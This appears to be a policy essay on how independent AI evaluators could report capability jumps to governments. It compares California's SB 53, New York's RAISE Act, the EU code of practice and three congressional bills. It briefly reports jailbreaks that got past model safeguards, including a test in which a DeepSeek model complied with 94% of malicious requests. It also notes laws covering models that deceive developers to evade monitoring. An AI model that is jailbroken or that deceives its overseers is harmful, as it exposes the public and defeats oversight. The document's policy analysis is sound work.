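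On 12 June 2026, the government made Anthropic withdraw access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision, which it said was triggered by a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting around the model's safeguards), and restored access on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls this a "pickup game", in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went along without agreeing on the facts. An evaluator's report could have given them a common starting point if both sides had trusted the evaluator.

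Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, also notes that export controls cover some information about weapons. A company that sends such findings to the wrong person could face civil penalties or prosecution, so it is safer to keep quiet. The bird flu researchers had a similar problem in 2012. Hersman wants a permanent centre where cleared staff from government and AI companies could exchange classified information, with legal protection for companies that share in good faith. Evaluators would need the same protection, and at least some of their staff would need security clearances.

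### What the law requires

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill, in 2024. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the controversy over that bill was one reason state legislators put less emphasis on liability and more on transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks.

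California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all follow this approach and put the duties on developers. None of them requires an external evaluator that finds a jump to tell a government. Whether the evaluator may do so depends mostly on its contract.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 |
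| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What developers publish | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where the public needs them to assess or reduce risks |
| Special protection for an evaluator's staff | None | None | Yes, for reporting breaches of the law |

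The deadlines wouldn't apply to the imagined water company result. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws' definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A successful attack on a simulated network harms nobody. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, though California excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The EU's deadlines are likewise for harm that has already happened, such as serious disruption to critical infrastructure, which developers must report within two days.

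California's government would learn of a jump more slowly. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summary is due every three months unless they agree on another reasonable schedule. If the evaluator found the jump the day after a developer sent its summary, the state might not hear for about 90 days. By then, a rival that had been 128 days behind would need only another 38 days to catch up. The public would learn something when the developer released the model and published the required report, but a model that stayed inside the company might never have a report.

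The EU's arrangement is better for officials because they don't need the developer's permission to see the evidence. Developers that sign the code must normally give the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their most capable models by the time they release it. They can't redact this report unless national security law requires it. The public gets a summary, from which the developer can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. This resembles tiered disclosure. But the reporting duty depends on a release, so it does little about a jump in a model that the company doesn't release.

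California allows developers to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. The law requires this redaction statement only for the developer's own documents, so the rule would not have applied to the passages Anthropic removed from METR's report in November. Legislators could easily extend it to outside evaluations.

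### Who can safely speak out

California's SB 53 protects employees of AI developers who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. An earlier version also covered contractors, but the final law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not protect someone who works for METR or SecureBio, or a freelance tester, even one who does the same work as a protected employee.

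The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York's general labour law partly makes up for this by protecting individual independent contractors as well as employees, so it could cover a freelancer whom the developer hired to attack its model. An evaluator's employee would mainly be protected against retaliation by the evaluator, but the retaliation they fear would probably come from the developer.

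EU law goes further. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also forbids some retaliation against the whistleblower's employer, such as cancelling its contract. This matters a lot to evaluators, because a developer can't fire their staff but can refuse to work with them again. But the directive protects reports of lawbreaking, and a jump in capability is not in itself a breach of any law. It is also unclear how much the directive would help an evaluator in California.

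Individual whistleblowing is a poor way to deliver a routine warning. One person has to take a large risk, and the evaluator's managers are left to explain that they knew nothing about it. An evaluator would do better to put a clause in its contract that lets it report serious dangers to a named government office at any time. The developer could receive the same report but could not delay it.

### What developers have promised to tell governments

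Some companies have made promises that go beyond the law. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard. Google DeepMind was less definite in its framework from the same year, saying that it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

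The mitigation condition makes Google DeepMind's promise much weaker as a warning. A developer that believed its safeguards were adequate would have no reason to tell anyone. Even if it were right about its own model, water companies would still need to know, because the next developer to reach the same capability might have worse safeguards or none.

AI companies' safety promises are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, which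 may differ from what they do, but an evaluator can't hold a company to a practice it hasn't written down.

Many of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for important decisions. California's law may unintentionally encourage this. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company would risk a fine if it clearly promised to notify the government within 48 hours of a jump, but very little if it promised only to consider doing so. A legal minimum for all companies would keep the more forthcoming ones from taking on a risk that their competitors avoid.

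### The three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that could set such a minimum. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws. The bottom row of the table is an inference from how each system would work.

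| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| When the government can intervene | If it finds a model dangerous | Before any release, since each one needs approval | Before release, or sooner with an emergency order |
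| How officials would probably hear of a jump | From an independent evaluation | From an application to release the model | From their own staff |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Its first version, from July, included incident reports, independent audits and published descriptions of models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation pointed out that it would also have overridden new state laws on those subjects. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan's November revision instead sets a federal floor and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. The act's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally backed the new version. The act is the least prescriptive of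 the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. Officials would hear about a jump when the developer applied for a licence, which is too late if the company has already used the model internally for months. The SAFE AI Act would handle that case better, because government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. It is also the only one of the three with both Democratic and Republican sponsors.

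The SAFE AI Act's main problem is that, apart from its emergency powers, which would start almost immediately, most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. If time horizons keep doubling every 4.2 months, they will grow about twentyfold in that time (2 to the power of 18/4.2), and evaluators would be testing very different models from the ones Congress had in mind.

Hashim and colleagues compare how the proposals would test and block models, but not their reporting deadlines, redaction rules or protection for whistleblowers. How useful the final law is to an evaluator will depend on those details. Under the FRONTIER or MONITOR Act, for example, an independent organisation could discover a jump while working under a contract that let the developer veto its report. Congress could prevent this by requiring the organisation to send its full findings to the regulator within a few days.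 There is some precedent for protecting individuals too, as the Great American AI Act, the long draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed, included provisions for whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Developers may need these terms before Congress acts. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so several companies could be negotiating contracts this month. Auditors who sign in a hurry are likely to accept whatever confidentiality clause the developer offers.

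### When nobody can recall the model

Every legal power to block a model works only if somebody still controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights. Users can then run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards with further training and keep it for as long as they like. A government can ask websites to take the files down, but it can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

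In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that they were behind the best American models, especially at software and cyber tasks, so there was no jump to report. But when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI named the models and published the figures, which was reasonable because anyone could already download them. The comparison deserves some caution, since CAISI belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American industry.

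Suppose CAISI had found that one of the DeepSeek models was far better than any other at attacking water companies. Telling the developer first would have achieved little, because DeepSeek could not have repaired the copies that people had already downloaded. An embargo of several months would mostly have kept defenders from learning about the threat while attackers experimented. CAISI should probably have warned infrastructure operators within days and the public soon afterwards. It would still have had good reason to withhold its elicitation method, perhaps for years. Many people might have had the model without knowing how to elicit the dangerous behaviour, and no later patch would have made the method harmless.

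The best time to test an open-weight model is before its release, when the developer can still withhold the weights if the result is alarming. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "High" danger threshold. Evaluators should test open-weight models in the same way, because any competent user can remove the safeguards once the weights are public.

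That option isn't available if a developer doesn't let outsiders test its models in advance, and foreign companies may not. Reports about closed models can then serve as an early warning. In one hypothetical case from the early-warning proposal, a dangerous biological design tool is six to twelve months ahead of similar tools from a much wider group of developers, some of whom might give theirs away. If water companies heard about a closed model's jump on day 24 and an open-weight equivalent arrived after six months, they would have about five months to prepare. So a coordinator shouldn't close a case just because the first developer has put good safeguards on its model.

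### Secrecy without an end date

The early-warning proposal works by limiting who knows about a capability, and it sets no date for telling everyone else. Companies' trade secrets would be exempt from freedom of information requests. If officials classified a report, the evaluator might not be able to mention it. A warning meant to give defenders a 24-day head start could stay secret for decades, because it is rarely any official's job to argue for releasing it.

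Some people would shorten the secret period or drop it. In Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the public deserves to hear about new capabilities sooner after developers notice them. A reader replied that it is easy to call for transparency but hard to share results without helping rival labs or hostile states. Both are right, and a deadline would partly satisfy both. The coordinator could publish the existence and rough size of each jump after, say, 45 days, the period CERT/CC uses for software flaws, and withhold the elicitation method. An official who wanted a longer delay would have to justify it to someone outside the agency.

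Hersman suggests two other remedies from intelligence work. Agencies can write a less secret version of a report for wider circulation, and they can set a date when the report's classification automatically drops. Neither guarantees that the public will see anything, but with either one, information stays secret indefinitely only if someone decides it should.

### Agencies that want the capability themselves

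A model that can break into a water company's network would also interest a spy agency. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so it could exploit the flaw itself. In April 2017, hackers published a stolen NSA tool that exploited it. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

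Kraprayoon and colleagues count the Vulnerabilities Equities Process among the existing parts of an early-warning system. American agencies use this process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own use, so it can also produce the outcome critics fear. The worry has grown since the White House put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of its Super Intelligence Force, as Hashim and Irwin reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026).

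Intelligence officials have less reason to suppress news of a jump in an AI model's capability than news of a software flaw. If an agency warns people about a flaw, it can no longer exploit that flaw once everyone has patched it. But a model that is good at finding flaws is still good at it after the public finds out, so the agency can go on using it. Officials might still want to delay the news, since foreign targets would strengthen their defences after a warning.

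Institutional separation would help with that. Hersman would keep her proposed centre separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement. The coordinator could also be a civilian office like CAISI, or a private body such as CERT/CC if Congress didn't create one. Evaluators can protect themselves by reporting to two bodies with different interests, such as a security agency and a health department, because it is harder for one agency to suppress a report when another has a copy.

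### People in other countries

An American early-warning system would warn Americans first. The proposal allows the government to pass reports to allies, including the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). Together with the United States, these countries have about 480 million people (about 6% of the world's population). A hospital in Brazil or Kenya faces the same attackers, often with less money for security, but would have to wait for a public announcement.

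Even close allies can't rely on being told, as Britain learned from the dispute over AISI's access and from Anthropic's refusal to show a parliamentary committee METR's full report. Hersman expects most other countries to fall further behind the United States and Britain in knowledge, because foreigners have limited access to the best models.

She thinks a fully international centre would take too long to negotiate and prefers a network of national ones, starting with the existing relationship between CAISI and AISI. This is realistic, but it would leave out most governments. It would be better for the rest if the private stage were a short delay before a public warning. A foreign hospital mainly needs to know that attacks are about to get easier and roughly when, and neither fact would help anyone build the model. An evaluator could agree in advance with CAISI and AISI to publish those two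 facts on a fixed day, whatever either government has done with its head start.
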